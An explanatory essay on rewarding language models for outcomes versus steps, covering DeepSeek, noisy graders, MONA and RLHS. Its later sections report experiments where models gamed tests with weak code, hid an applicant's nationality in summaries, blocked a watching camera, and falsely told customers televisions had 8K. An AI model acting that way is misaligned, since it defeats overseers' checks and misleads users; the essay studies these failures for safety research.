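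DeepSeek instead rewarded its first reasoning model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also avoided learned graders of final answers on these tasks, for the same reason. Its results are therefore as much evidence for using fixed checks over learned graders as for rewarding outcomes over steps.

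When DeepSeek rewarded only final answers, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. This was a small amount of choice-based feedback, which DeepSeek used because it wanted readable reasoning as well as right answers.

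### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that under certain conditions outcome supervision needs at most moderately more data than process supervision. In their method, the learner looks for a value for each step such that the values add up to the observed totals, much as someone could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the total. The error in predicting how well a new way of behaving will do is then at most about

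*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of recorded attempts, |*R*| is the number of reward rules the learner considers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the new behaviour. If the new behaviour takes some step in some situation ten times as often as the data do, *C* is at least 10.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward rule is among those the learner considers and that the data cover every step the new behaviour would take. It also allows the number of attempts needed to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so "not much harder" can still mean much more data.

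For language models, coverage is the main difficulty. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. If a step's value doesn't depend on earlier choices, the data contain each option half the time, and *C* is only 2. But when a model writes text, its situation at each step includes everything it has written so far. Any particular sequence then appears on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, so *C* is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition loses its advantage in this case. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when a learner has to collect its own attempts, learning from outcomes can take exponentially more of them than learning from feedback on every step.

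Developers can also turn outcomes into step-level rewards by having a model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 40% of the time before a step and 60% of the time after it, the step's *advantage* is the difference, +0.20. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe to use as rewards, but that rewarding the chance of success itself can teach the model the wrong thing.

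For example, suppose one two-step route has a 90% chance of success after each step. Another has a 20% chance after the first step, because the model usually gets the second step wrong, but success is certain if it gets that step right. Adding up these chances gives 1.8 for the first route and 1.2 for the second, even though the second is better when done correctly. Adding up the advantages, which are the changes in the chance of success at each step, ranks the routes correctly. If the model starts with a 50% chance, the advantages total 0.4 for the first route and 0.5 for the second.

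### Training with unreliable graders

A program can check a numerical answer, but tests for computer code miss some bugs, and models that grade essays make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models what happens when a grader is unreliable. Let *α* be the chance that it fails a right answer and *β* the chance that it passes a wrong one. What matters is

1 − *α* − *β*

which is also what determined how much hard work paid when supervisors made errors. If it is positive, right answers gradually replace wrong ones, and the noise mostly just slows this down. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. A grader that passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones scores 0.3, so it still teaches the right lesson.

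Experiments with wrong answer keys are less reassuring. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that training with up to 30% wrong answers in the key did little harm in most settings. For a model called Qwen, even 70% did little harm in maths and science, but 50% hurt performance on graph problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 50% wrong answers badly hurt training, and five newer training algorithms didn't help.

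The two experimental papers disagree partly because they use different models and tasks. Their results may both look worse than the theory predicts because the theory's grader can make a different mistake on each attempt, while an error in an answer key is the same every time. More attempts at the same question can't average out that error, and the model may memorize the wrong answer. In the first paper, another model, Llama, learned wrong labels nearly as fast as right ones.

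### Current practice

Recent papers generally reward the final result where a program can check it, and add feedback on steps for a particular purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes outcome rewards as easy to collect and scale but sparse. Step rewards give more feedback but are harder to collect and, if badly designed, easier to exploit. Some developers combine the two. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests mixtures that give the steps 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight, and scores the steps by comparing them with worked solutions. This is simple, but it could penalize a valid method that the worked solution didn't use.

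*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a system for training agents that separates the two kinds of feedback. One check tests whether the agent completed the task. Another penalizes individual messages for clear errors, such as an invalid or repeated tool request. Without this second check, an agent that succeeded despite such errors would also receive credit for them, the problem Otto called dumb luck.

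Feedback on steps matters more when a right answer isn't enough. *FaithMed* (2026) checks each step of a medical argument against a rubric during training, because a model can reach the right conclusion without following the evidence. Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek went back to using a learned judge of reasoning for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), less than a year after dropping step-level rewards. The company trained a model to find faults in proofs, added a second check on whether those faults were real, and used this checking system to train a model that writes proofs.

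Other researchers try to make step-level feedback harder to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with fixed programmatic checks on each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Both methods still risk penalizing a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning, which can make that reasoning less informative.

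This is close to what Uesato and colleagues recommended in 2022, which was to judge outcomes when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and the process otherwise.

### Judging steps by foresight

Feedback on steps can also stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in ways that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to use early steps to make later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that the model can still learn long plans, but training encourages only those that look sensible to the overseer.

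They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't seen.
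- A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary and scored almost perfectly. With MONA, it scored about 70% and didn't use nationality.
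- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and scored with both. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

In the first two settings, both methods used identical rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards affected earlier steps, not from better supervision.

MONA can't stop a model from exploiting the reward within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model sometimes wrote code that only listed the expected answers. MONA also makes it hard for a model to learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the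 systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

### Judging advice by hindsight

A model can also learn to manipulate an overseer's expectations about how a choice will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one version right after the conversation and the other only after finding out whether the chosen product met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots.

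| | Rated at once | Rated after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A customer who bought something unsuitable scored −1 for benefit, and one who bought nothing scored 0. People liked both chatbots equally at first, but the one trained on first impressions left them worse off on average than buying nothing. In one example, it falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the other chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

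These results seem to conflict with MONA, which forbids judging a step by its actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested breaking that rule by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each loan summary and scoring the summary on whether the decision was right. The model again hid the nationality in its summary, and the fixed copy detected it.

Hindsight failed there because the fixed copy took the summary as input, so the model could influence the result through what it wrote. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot could influence what the customer bought, but the simulation determined whether the product was suitable without using the conversation. Falsely claiming that a television had 8K resolution could not make it suitable. The results also involved no luck, because a product either met the customer's needs or didn't, so a bad purchase was fair evidence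 of bad advice. If luck had affected the results, the raters could have shown the same outcome bias as the people who judged the heart surgeon.

Hindsight is therefore better when a model can flatter the overseer but can't tamper with the result. Foresight is better when the model can tamper with how the result is measured and the overseer can still judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that, for future models more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and find other ways to catch deception within a step. For agents that operate a computer, one suggestion in the discussion under their blog post is to show the overseer only the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The overseer could then catch simple mistakes without rewarding the agent for a longer scheme.
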